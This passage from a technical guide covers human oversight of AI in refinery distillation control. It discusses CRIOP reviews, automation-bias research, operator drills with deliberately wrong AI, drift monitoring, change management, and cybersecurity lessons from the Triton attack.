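The acceptance test checks the equipment and the timing, and CRIOP can help the plant find what the test leaves out. The first version of CRIOP, published in 1990, covered offshore control rooms, and the method now covers onshore ones too. The 2025 edition adds questions about AI and "meaningful human control", which means having the time, information and organisation to act before an incident occurs.

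A review brings operators, designers and managers together for two to five days of meetings, and takes 10 to 30 working days in total. The group first goes through checklists, choosing the questions that suit the project. For the reflux AI, the most useful ones might be these:

| CRIOP question, in short | Evidence the group could ask for |
|---|---|
| Do operators have enough time and information to act before an incident? | The time budget and the 29 takeovers |
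| Can the operator easily take over in an emergency or system failure? | The switch tests with a frozen program and an unplugged cable |
| Does the system fail gradually, with a person still in control? | The stops at ten points in a manoeuvre |
| Does the warning alarm leave time to act before the trip limit? | The alarm setting and the latest useful switch |
| Can operators start safety systems manually from the control room? | The trip test with the screens off |
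| Does the operator always know when the AI is on, has changed mode or has switched itself off? | A demonstration of each change on the console |
| Are there enough trained staff to carry out the fallback procedures? | The night-shift roster and the simulator records |

A "yes" without evidence should count as an open item, because the people who designed the override may be the ones answering.

The second part of CRIOP analyses a few scenarios in detail, at a rate of one to three a day. The group draws a diagram with a row for each person or system and time running from left to right, then connects each event to its causes. For the reflux error, the rows would include the AI, the DCS, the drum, the board operator and a field operator. The diagram would show the drum running dry at 12 minutes and the operator's switch at 14, so even someone who had never seen the calculation would see that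 the switch came too late.

At each operator event, the group asks what the operator can perceive, how they would interpret it and what they would expect to happen next. It also asks whether they have time to do the task and correct a mistake. Then it looks for other actions the operator might reasonably take. An operator who sees the drum's level falling might suspect a leak and send a field operator to look for it, which could use up all 12 minutes. That finding would support an alarm for the imbalance between reflux and vapour, rather than one that only indicates a low level.

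Johnsen and colleagues want scenarios in which several safeguards fail, since major accidents usually involve more than one failure. The group could add a stuck level transmitter and a colleague who is away from the console to a scenario. The review should then show whether the override works only with good instruments and a full crew.

CRIOP's results depend on who attends and how openly they speak, because the method takes no measurements of its own. Its AI appendix is also preliminary. It draws mainly on aviation, and Barry Kirwan, who wrote it, recommends reviewing it within one or two years. The appendix wrongly states that the EU AI Act bans language models in safety-critical situations; the act contains no such general ban. A plant can use the appendix's questions to find weaknesses in its override, but should take its legal duties from the act.

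## How well operators catch AI errors and take over

Even when there is enough time to override the AI, the operator must notice that something is wrong, understand it and be able to run the plant without the AI. People often manage this, but not reliably, and most experiments tested students or people in other professions instead of working plant operators. According to a much older argument, the problem may get worse as the AI improves.

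### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, and her argument has six premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, and has to monitor the automation as well.
2. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, the first may perform like the second.
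3. Knowledge of the process also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
4. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.
5. People are poor at watching for rare events. Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
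6. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The operator also must take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. If the level in a reflux drum starts to swing after a takeover, an operator who is out of practice may not know whether the cause is a fault in the column or their own corrections being too large.

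Before the AI took over at ENEOS Materials, operators adjusted the column's valves about 48 times in a 12-hour shift. Operators who joined later may have had very little of that practice. Bainbridge expected this problem, since the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would lack that experience.

She also warned that good control can hide a fault. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the AI can hold the level at 50% by adding steam until the steam valve is fully open. The level then falls with little warning. An alarm for unusual valve positions would reveal the problem earlier than a level alarm.

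The premises fit some control rooms better than others. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, but a board operator also answers alarms, changes set points and talks to field staff. Bainbridge acknowledges that frequent alarms give operators practice, so her argument is most worrying for a reliable AI on a quiet unit. She suggests that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

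### Relying on the AI too much or too little

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a computer's output. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on how nuclear regulators might use AI, distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is ignoring an aid that is right.

| Error | Example in a distillation column |
|---|---|
| Omission: missing what the AI did not flag | The fault detector stays silent while cooling fails, so the operator dismisses a rise in pressure |
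| Commission: following the AI when it is wrong | The adviser blames a faulty sensor, and the operator leaves the heat on although a field gauge confirms the high pressure |
| Under-reliance: ignoring good advice | The adviser correctly warns that the drum is emptying, and the operator treats it as another false alert |

Operators can wrongly reject good advice or follow bad advice, and reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 suggestions a year and 950 are right. If operators reject 20% of the right ones and follow 10% of the wrong ones, they reject good advice 190 times and follow bad advice five times. The five may still matter more if one of them leads to overpressure. A plant should therefore record both kinds of error and consider their consequences as well as their number.

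### Experiments in simulated control rooms

In one of the larger process-control experiments, researchers at Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). Each volunteer ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms.

| Group | Alarms | Help with the response |
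|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | Paper procedures |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | Paper procedures |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On-screen procedures |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On-screen procedures and AI suggestions |

Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, standing in for operators. After an hour of training, they spent an hour on three faults: a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank, a failed nitrogen supply to the same tank, and a failed temperature controller that could let the reactor overheat. The AI used a probability model based on expert knowledge to find the fault and choose a response. It used reinforcement learning to refine the recommended settings.

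Published results from this simulator differ on situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what the process is doing and will do next. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI improved performance and reduced mental workload, but that awareness may fall as people come to depend on it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed data from 47 participants with and without the AI, also reports lower workload, but higher awareness.

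The way the researchers measured awareness may explain part of the disagreement. They questioned participants during each fault, for example about which alarm to check first and what would change next. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants answered at around minutes 6, 8 and 12, but questions to the AI group began as early as minute 2. Some of that group's questions were about the AI's suggestion instead of the plant, so a participant could answer them by reading the screen, without understanding the fault.

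The observers saw more under-reliance on the AI than blind trust in it. Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Several did not immediately notice a suggestion. When participants tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, the two sometimes seemed to conflict, and the participants then stopped using the AI. Group 2, which used ranked alarms and paper procedures, rated its procedural support slightly higher on average than the other groups rated theirs. The rating measures satisfaction rather than how well people handled the faults, but it suggests that a plant should first rank its alarms properly.

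During the reactor fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it alone. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

All three scenarios were equipment faults, so they do not show how often participants would have caught a wrong suggestion. The nuclear evidence has a similar gap. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues tested software that helps reactor operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event. Abbas and colleagues report that the software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each among 32 trained graduate students. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, and the software used fixed rules. The more recent *NuHF Claw* test used an AI assistant but included only three students.

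### When the automation fails

Older experiments did make the automation fail. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies that compared lower and higher degrees of automation in process control, aviation and other fields. For each study, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if it tends to do neither.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
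|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to leave people worse at taking over when it failed. The losses after a failure were most consistent when the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. The average for that change was −0.90, though it appears to rest on only two experiments. For a control room, this suggests that an AI that explains what is happening in the column carries less risk than one that also tells the operator which valve to move.

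These numbers measure how consistently performance fell, not by how much. Students took part in 14 of the 18 studies, and some studies found no loss. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex work such as reactor operation, doubt that findings about levels of automation can predict performance in that work. They argue that complex systems behave in ways that simple tasks do not reveal, and they prefer to derive design principles from observations of complex work. Their objection is a good reason to test a plant's own crews, since the averages cannot predict how those crews would manage a takeover, but it is not evidence that the crews would do well.

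### How often people follow wrong advice

The best figures on the effects of wrong AI advice come from outside process control. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not change how often experts followed wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

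The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Stein reports a similar range, 6% to 11%, across controlled studies of clinicians. A plant should not use these figures as an operator's probability of failure on demand (PFD), because they include only the correct judgements that wrong advice overturned.

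*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. The experiment did not test errors of omission, where the AI misses something and gives no warning.

Working operators may do better than these figures suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and other studies of this kind that did find automation bias found a much weaker effect. But the medical experts who judged tissue samples were also doing specialist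 work, and expertise made no clear difference in the 2014 meta-analysis.

Experiments on students could underestimate or overestimate how well operators catch AI errors. Students lack an operator's knowledge of the plant, which should make them worse at catching errors. But they have not spent three years with an AI that is nearly always right, so they could be more alert than an operator at the end of a quiet night shift. A two-hour experiment also cannot measure the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge describes.

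### Lower workload and help for new operators

One can reasonably reply to Bainbridge that operators already make mistakes without AI, often because they have too much to do, and that an aid that reduces their work could leave them more time to think. Both accounts of the formaldehyde experiments report lower workload, and Bainbridge herself cites research in which an autopilot freed pilots to plan ahead during an emergency. New operators may benefit most, as the Port Arthur refinery reported.

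AI can also improve decisions when it is right. Stein describes a trial in which GPT-4, a language model, raised clinicians' accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. A plant that withheld good AI advice from its operators to preserve their skills might therefore cause more errors than it prevented.

But these benefits appear while the AI is working, and new operators who have always had it are the most likely to struggle without it. A plant can get much of the benefit by teaching newcomers to run the unit with conventional controls first, then adding the AI. It should test them with and without the AI before they work alone, because faster performance with the AI does not show that they have learned the process.

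### What helps, and how good the evidence is

Showing the evidence behind advice is a popular way to help people catch AI errors, with mixed results. In a large randomised study that Stein describes, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased and by 9.1 points when the biased AI also gave explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mancuso (2025) reports that clear reasoning increases operators' trust, but more trust is harmful when the advice is wrong.

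The kind of explanation may matter. Bye describes Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between "seeing into" automation, or learning how it works internally, and "seeing through" it to its purpose and reasons. He considers the second more realistic for AI. A control-room display could show the two or three readings behind the AI's advice next to one that the AI did not use. If the AI recommends more reflux because the drum is nearly full, the operator could compare its level reading with a second transmitter. This seems more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, though that clinical study did not test it.

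Asking for the operator's view first could also prevent the AI from influencing the operator's diagnosis. Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding suggestions until the operator chooses to see them, based on their observations rather than a test. The participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* and *What is Human in Judgment?* gave their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones. Hiding advice also slows operators down, and some people in the formaldehyde experiment wanted the AI when they were short of time. A plant could ask for the operator's view first when there are at least 20 or 30 minutes to act, and show approved instructions immediately in faster events.

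The AI could also check the operator's plan. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a railway assistant that could assess a dispatcher's proposed change to the timetable. In a refinery, the operator might propose a reflux of 60 tonnes an hour and the AI would predict the drum's level, so the operator would still practise making decisions. Mussi and colleagues report no experiment testing whether this works, and note that real examples of people and AI learning from each other are rare.

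Rejecting an AI's advice should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If an operator can accept a target with one click but must write a justification to refuse it, the operator will probably accept some bad targets.

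To help operators keep their manual skills, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. This advice rests on sound reasoning about how skills fade, but no experiment described here shows how much practice a refinery operator needs.

Running a column by hand for half an hour per shift may use little extra steam. Suppose the column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour under manual control and 6 with the AI, the same 40% saving that Yokogawa reports. Over a 12-hour shift, it would use 72 tonnes with the AI throughout, 74 with half an hour of manual control, and 120 entirely by hand. The crew should run it manually when the column is steady and well away from its limits, with the trips in service. This keeps up the operator's feel for the valves but gives no practice in diagnosing a fault.

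Simulator drills in which the AI is deliberately wrong can give operators practice catching its errors. Stein reports that in aviation research, training reduces automation bias more when people experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them. This is the best-supported training measure here, although it does not eliminate the bias and the evidence comes from pilots, not control-room operators.

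Bye goes further and suggests mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators active, though he calls this a "wild idea" and has not tested it. Bad advice belongs in a simulator because it would be dangerous on a live plant. Bainbridge also warns that operators stop trusting a computer whose failure rate is artificially raised.

Workload limits are harder to set. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation therefore seems most useful when people are busy, which is also when they have the least time to check it. Managers should not use the time an AI saves to give each operator more units unless the crew can still cope when the AI fails on all those units at once. A drill can test this better than a workload questionnaire given on a normal day.

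It also helps to make one person clearly responsible for each decision. Stein cites experiments in which a sense of personal accountability reduced errors of omission and commission, while following procedures did not give the same protection. Teams were no better than individuals at catching what the automation had missed. During an upset, the shift supervisor could name one person to check the AI's advice against an independent reading, rather than assume that someone will.

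### A drill with a wrong AI

The drill below covers both the AI that sets a column's reflux and an adviser on the same console. Each operator does eight simulator runs, which take about half a day in total. The pass marks are examples.

| Runs | What the AI does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Gives correct advice about a real fault | The operator takes the advised action, or another safe one, in time in every run |
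| One | Recommends more reflux because the drum's level transmitter has stuck high | The operator checks the second transmitter and rejects the advice |
| One | Gives no alert while the cooling water slowly fails | The operator responds to the ordinary alarm and makes the column safe before the relief valves open |
| One | Holds the reflux at 90 tonnes an hour while only 65 condense | The fallback has control within the 9.5 minutes allowed by the time budget |
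| One | Stops completely just before a change of feed | The operator controls the reflux by hand for an hour, keeps the drum's level between 30% and 70%, and causes no trip |

The runs should come in random order and include the other alarms that each fault would set off. A colleague should be away from the console in at least one run. The four runs with correct advice are essential because without them an operator could pass by rejecting everything. Instructors should explain that the AI fails far more often in the drill than in the plant, so that operators do not learn to distrust it.

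After each run, the operator says what they thought was happening, which reading convinced them and what they expected next. Some participants in the formaldehyde experiment found such questions intrusive during a fault, so it is better to wait until the run ends. The answers can show that someone reached the right action by luck, that a button was badly placed or that nobody noticed a suggestion.

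Eight runs can reveal weaknesses in one operator's training but are too few to measure an error rate. Three of the eight test whether the operator notices an AI error, so ten operators doing the drill once a year would give the plant 30 such runs, about as many as the override's acceptance test needs. The error rate from those runs would be an average over three different errors, and it would mean little if operators had told each other what to expect. Instructors therefore need to change the faults every year.

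An operator who fails the hour of manual control needs more practice before working alone on a unit that the AI normally runs. If several operators fail the same run, the plant should restrict the AI to advice, tighten its limits or add an automatic guard, because more training probably won't solve the problem. The plant should then repeat the drill before restoring the AI's authority.

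## Keeping the system safe in service

The tests and drills only cover the plant as it was when staff ran them. After handover, the refinery may buy a different crude oil, a heat exchanger may foul, a technician may fit a new transmitter, or the supplier may send an update. Any of these changes can make the AI less accurate even though its program still runs normally.

### What changes after handover

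| Change | Possible effect on the AI |
|---|---|
| New feed or fuel | The column settles at temperatures and flows that were rare in the training data |
| Fouling | The same steam flow delivers less heat, so predictions become steadily worse |
| Replaced sensor | The new transmitter reads half a degree higher, which looks like a change in the process |
| Retuned loop | The valve responds faster, so patterns learned over several minutes no longer fit |
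| Supplier's update | The software filters or time-stamps readings differently, or runs another model |

The three nuclear regulators distinguish data drift, in which the training data no longer represent the data the plant produces, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the process itself. A new crude can cause data drift, and comparing inputs with the training data may reveal it. Fouling causes model drift because it changes the relationship between steam and temperature. Each reading may still be within its usual range, so staff also need to compare the model's predictions with what happens.

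### How a fouled condenser can hide a failed pump

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two pumps supply cooling water to a column's condenser, and the plant does not measure the water flow. A detector predicts the temperature of the liquid leaving the condenser from the vapour flow and the temperature of the incoming water. The residual (the measured temperature minus the predicted one) normally stays within 1°C of zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds 4°C. If one pump fails, the liquid leaves 6°C warmer, which triggers the alarm.

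Deposits then build up in the condenser and warm the liquid by 0.5°C a month. After six months the residual averages 3°C, and normal variation begins to push it to the threshold. Operators complain of false alarms, so an engineer doubles the threshold to 8°C. Eight months later the complaints return, and the engineer doubles it again.

| Time | Residual from fouling | Threshold | Residual if a pump fails | Alarm for the failed pump? |
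|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0°C | 4°C | 6°C | Yes |
| Month 6, after the first change | 3°C | 8°C | 9°C | Yes |
| Month 14, after the second change | 7°C | 16°C | 13°C | No |
| Month 18, after cleaning | 0°C | 16°C | 6°C | No |

The first change did little harm, which probably made the second easier to approve. Cleaning the condenser then made the detector even less useful, because the residual returned to zero but nobody restored the threshold.

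By month 6 the condenser had lost some of its capacity, so the column had less margin if a pump failed. The alarms that month were therefore not really false, but the detector should have sent the warning to a maintenance engineer instead of the operator.

Retraining the model in month 14 would have made it treat the fouled condenser as normal. The engineer could then have returned the threshold to 4°C, and the detector would again have caught a failed pump. But after the condenser was cleaned, the liquid would have been 7°C cooler than the model predicted. A failed pump would then have moved the residual from −7°C to −1°C, which looks normal.

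A better design keeps the original model and threshold but treats slow and fast changes separately. The residual's 30-day average tracks fouling, and maintenance staff plan a cleaning when it reaches 4°C. The alarm uses the difference between the latest residual and that average, so a failed pump still adds 6°C to the difference however fouled the condenser is. The detector must stop updating the average during an alarm, or the fault will gradually raise the average and shrink the difference. Staff must also reset the average after cleaning.

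Villarreal and colleagues, who also doubled a threshold in their pump study, suggest choosing a threshold only after comparing the errors in normal operation with the errors after realistic faults of different sizes. In the condenser example, replaying one simulated pump failure beforehand would have been enough to reject the second change.

### What to track and when to switch the AI off

The plant should set limits before the AI enters service, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. The limits below are examples for the condenser's detector and the AI that sets the column's reflux.

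| Quantity | Investigate when | Switch the AI off when |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's 30-day average residual | It passes 4°C | It passes 8°C |
| False alarms | There are more than two in 30 days | There is more than one a day for a week |
| Missed faults | An operator or another alarm finds any fault first | The detector misses a type of fault it caught in testing |
| Time outside the operating envelope | It exceeds 5% of the month | The column leaves the envelope |
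| Overrides by operators | There are ten in a month, against a usual four | An operator has to override an unsafe target |
| Actions by the guard | It blocks a target or switches to the fallback | It does so three times in a week |

Missed faults are the hardest to count because the detector doesn't record them. Staff have to look for them in trip reports, repair records and field rounds. They can also add a simulated fault to a copy of each month's data and check whether the detector still finds it.

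The limit for overrides allows for chance. If operators override the AI four times a month on average, and the overrides are independent, the probability of ten or more in one month is

$$P(X \ge 10) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{e^{-4}\,4^k}{k!} \approx 0.008$$

or about one month in ten years. Ten overrides therefore probably mean that something has changed, though it may be harmless. Operators should choose a reason from a short list, such as an unsafe target, poor product quality, a faulty sensor or planned work. One override for an unsafe target is more serious than ten for planned work. A fall to zero also deserves attention, because operators may have stopped checking the AI.

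Monthly figures can hide a problem that occurs in only one operating mode. If a refinery runs an unusual crude for three days a month, the AI could perform badly on all three and still have a good monthly average. Staff should therefore break the figures down by feed, load and season.

The shift supervisor should be able to switch the AI off without permission, and someone outside production should approve turning it back on. The console should show when a detector is off.

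### Which changes need a new hazard review

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, calls for a formal management-of-change process. Engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff review each change before a manager authorises it. This process is usually slower than updating office software, so CISA also recommends a faster route for fixing security weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.

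Every change to the AI or its surroundings should get at least a brief review under this process. The table suggests which changes also require reopening the hazard study.

| Change | New hazard review? | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor replaced with the same type | No | Calibrate it and compare residuals before and after |
| Sensor with a different range or location | Yes | Repeat the replay and shadow running |
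| Feed within the tested range | No | Watch the residuals during the changeover |
| Feed outside the tested range | Yes | Keep the AI off until new tests are complete |
| Retuned loop that follows the AI's target | Yes | Test the AI and the loop together on the simulator |
| New pump, valve or heat exchanger | Yes | Recalculate the limits and the time the fallback needs |
| New alarm threshold or output limit | Yes | Replay known faults with the new setting |
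| Retrained model | Yes | Return to the first test the change could affect |
| Security patch that leaves the model unchanged | Only if it affects timing or outputs | Test it on the plant's type of hardware |
| New language model behind an operator's assistant | Yes | Repeat a fixed set of questions, including some with no answer in the manuals |
| More authority for the AI | Yes | Repeat the full test sequence |

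Retraining changes how the AI turns readings into decisions, though it can look like routine maintenance because the server, screens and product name stay the same. Suppose the old model handles 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the retrained one handles 970. The new model might have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 20 new ones, one of which could be missing a loss of cooling. Staff should compare the two models case by case and reject the new one if it misses a dangerous fault that the old one caught. The pump study shows that this can happen, because the seventh fault interfered with the classifier's learning of the original six.

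Recent data can also be a poor basis for retraining. After three years of closed-loop control, most of the column's records come from reflux rates the AI chose, so they contain little information about other rates. The three nuclear regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it performs worse on new data.

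### Returning to an earlier version

If an update goes wrong, staff need a way back that they have already practised:

1. Switch to the fallback, then save the faulty version and its logs for investigation.
2. Load the last approved model together with its thresholds, input settings and supporting software.
3. Compare the files' digital fingerprints with those in the change record.
4. Check that the sensors, valves and loop settings still match the ones used with that version.
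5. Run a fixed set of test cases and a period of shadow running before an operator restores control.

The fourth step may rule out the old version. If technicians have since replaced a transmitter with one in a different location, the old model could misread the new signal. The column should then stay on its fallback until engineers have tested a suitable version.

CISA recommends backing up the full system immediately before and after each configuration change. It also advises plants to test the backups regularly on a development system and keep the licensed engineering software on site. Otherwise, a plant might find during an emergency that it has the right files but cannot load them.

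### A frozen model or one that keeps learning

A frozen model stays the same until staff replace it. A learning model updates itself from live data, so it can adapt to a new crude oil or a hot summer without waiting for a software release. However, the three nuclear regulators point out that earlier evidence of its performance can quickly become obsolete.

Learning can also hide a slow fault. Suppose a detector corrects its prediction each day by a fraction $a$ of the latest residual. If fouling warms the liquid by $s$ degrees a day, the residual levels off at about

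$$r = \frac{s}{a}$$

With fouling of 0.5°C a month, or about 0.017°C a day, and a daily correction of 1%, the residual settles at about 1.7°C. It never reaches the 4°C threshold, however badly the condenser fouls. The frozen detector would start to raise alarms after six months.

For anything that can affect safety, a frozen model is a better choice than one that changes every day. The plant can still get much of the benefit of learning. Engineers can train a new version away from the plant, run it in shadow beside the current one, and release it through management of change. This lets them refine the model with new plant data, as CISA and its partners recommend. Accuracy may fall between releases, but staff always know which version they tested.

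### Keeping attackers away from the AI and the valves

An attacker could make the AI give the same wrong targets that drift can cause, but at the worst possible moment. Zero trust security assumes an attacker may already be inside the network, so every user, device and program must show that it is entitled to the access it requests. CISA warns against applying office security methods unchanged in a plant, where equipment may be decades old and a blocked command could be dangerous.

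The most useful barrier for a fault detector is a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. The plant sends a copy of its sensor data out through the diode, and the detector shows its alerts on a separate screen. An attacker who took over the detector could still mislead operators with false alerts but would have no network route back to the valves.

The reflux AI has to write to the DCS, so it cannot be on the far side of a diode. It should run inside the control network and keep working if the plant cuts its outside connections. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points. The AI might read 40 measurements but write only the reflux target, with the DCS enforcing the limits on that target. A strong reason not to use a cloud service for closed-loop control is that it would need a permanent inbound connection to send targets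 into the plant.

The AI also needs an account that no person or other program uses. If it shared the operators' account, an investigator could not tell who had changed a target, and blocking the AI would lock out the operators. CISA recommends keeping the identity systems of the office and control networks separate, because an attacker could otherwise use stolen office credentials to get into the plant's systems. Logs should be stored outside the control network, where neither the AI nor an attacker on its server can alter them.

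A digital signature on each target lets the DCS check that it came from the AI. CISA considers signatures generally safer than full encryption in a plant, because an expired certificate will not stop operations if the messages remain readable. A signature proves only where a target came from, so the DCS must still check the target's value.

Suppliers often want remote access to tune their products. CISA says attackers have entered networks through both suppliers' connections and trusted software updates, and it strongly recommends sending all remote access through one hardened computer called a jump host. The plant can require more than one proof of identity there, record each session and open the connection only for agreed periods.

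An AI supplier should not need access to the live controls. It can work on exported data and a test copy, then deliver the new model as a signed file for the plant's staff to check and install. No supplier's connection should be able to change a live target or move an actuator.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia using malicious software known as Triton. E&E News identifies the site as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. Two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline on the evening of 4 August, while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. There had been an earlier shutdown, and Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that US prosecutors say the attack triggered emergency shutdowns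 twice.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the office network through the control network to the safety system. Triton could have given them complete remote control of that system. Bugs in the malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. Without those bugs, the plant might have kept running with trips that would not work when needed. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

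Triton did not involve AI, but it shows why an AI and a trip must not share an access path. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), citing an American analysis, notes that a weakened safety system does not by itself disrupt a process that is running normally. The damage could be much greater if an attacker also interfered with the process. A closed-loop AI can already change the process, so if its server, account or supplier's connection also gave access to the safety system, one intrusion could raise the column's pressure and disable the trip.

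The usual risk calculation would be wrong if an attacker could reach the trip. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 means that the trip fails by itself about once in every 100 demands. An attacker may disable the trip before upsetting the column, in which case its PFD during the attack is 1.

The FBI recommends isolating the safety network and using a one-way gateway for any application that needs its data. An AI could then receive data on whether a trip has acted but could not send anything back. The computers that engineers use to program the safety system should connect to no other network, and operators' screens should show an alarm whenever someone puts a safety controller in programming mode. Maintenance equipment has to be separate too, because a laptop that staff use for both the AI and the trip would reconnect the two networks.

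### Responding to a compromised model

CISA advises plants to decide in advance when to disconnect systems and who may do it. It recommends reviewing the plan at least quarterly and testing it at least once a year. For the column, the first responses might be these:

| Suspected target | First response |
|---|---|
| Detector outside the control network | Hide its alerts, disconnect it and rely on the ordinary alarms |
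| Closed-loop AI | Block its account, switch to the fallback and check every target and limit it could have changed |
| DCS or the data on its screens | Use independent instruments and follow the procedure for reaching a safe state |
| Safety system | Begin a controlled shutdown, because the trips may not work |

CISA supports a shutdown in the last case because shutting down can limit the harm to financial loss. Disconnecting a network that the process depends on can also be dangerous, so operators need to help write the plan.

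Staff should copy the suspect model and its logs before restoring anything, then restore a version from before the intrusion. They should also check the training data, since training a new model on altered records could reproduce the attacker's changes. They should do the same for any other unit that runs the same model.

### Records for an investigation

After an incident, an investigator should be able to feed the saved inputs into the saved model and get the same output. A language model may produce a different output when rerun, so the plant also has to save the original output. All the clocks must agree, because a one-minute error could make it look as if the AI acted before an alarm when it acted afterwards.

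Storage is seldom a good reason to discard data, since 1,000 eight-byte readings recorded every second take up about 250 gigabytes a year. Once a year, someone who was not on shift should try to reconstruct an ordinary hour from the records alone, to find any gaps before an accident happens. The checklist below covers both advisory and closed-loop AI.

| Record to keep | What it lets an investigator establish |
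|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings, and the values the AI received after filtering | Whether the AI had correct and current data |
| Every output, with its time and any confidence score | What the AI recommended or commanded |
| Targets the DCS accepted or blocked, and actual valve positions | Whether the output affected the process |
| Version of the model, software, thresholds and limits | Which system was running |
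| Operating mode, and each switch between the AI, the fallback and manual | Who or what had control |
| Alarms and advice on the console, with the operator's responses | What the operator could see, and when |
| Overrides and their reasons | Whether operators had noticed a problem before |
| For an assistant: the question, the passages it retrieved, their revision dates and the full answer | Whether a wrong answer came from the search, the document or the model |
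| Changes, approvals, test results and backups | What had changed since the AI last worked properly |
| Logins, remote sessions and file transfers | Whether someone could have tampered with the system |
| Calibration records, laboratory results and field readings | What was really happening in the process |
| Accounts from the operators, taken soon after the event | What they believed was happening and why they acted |
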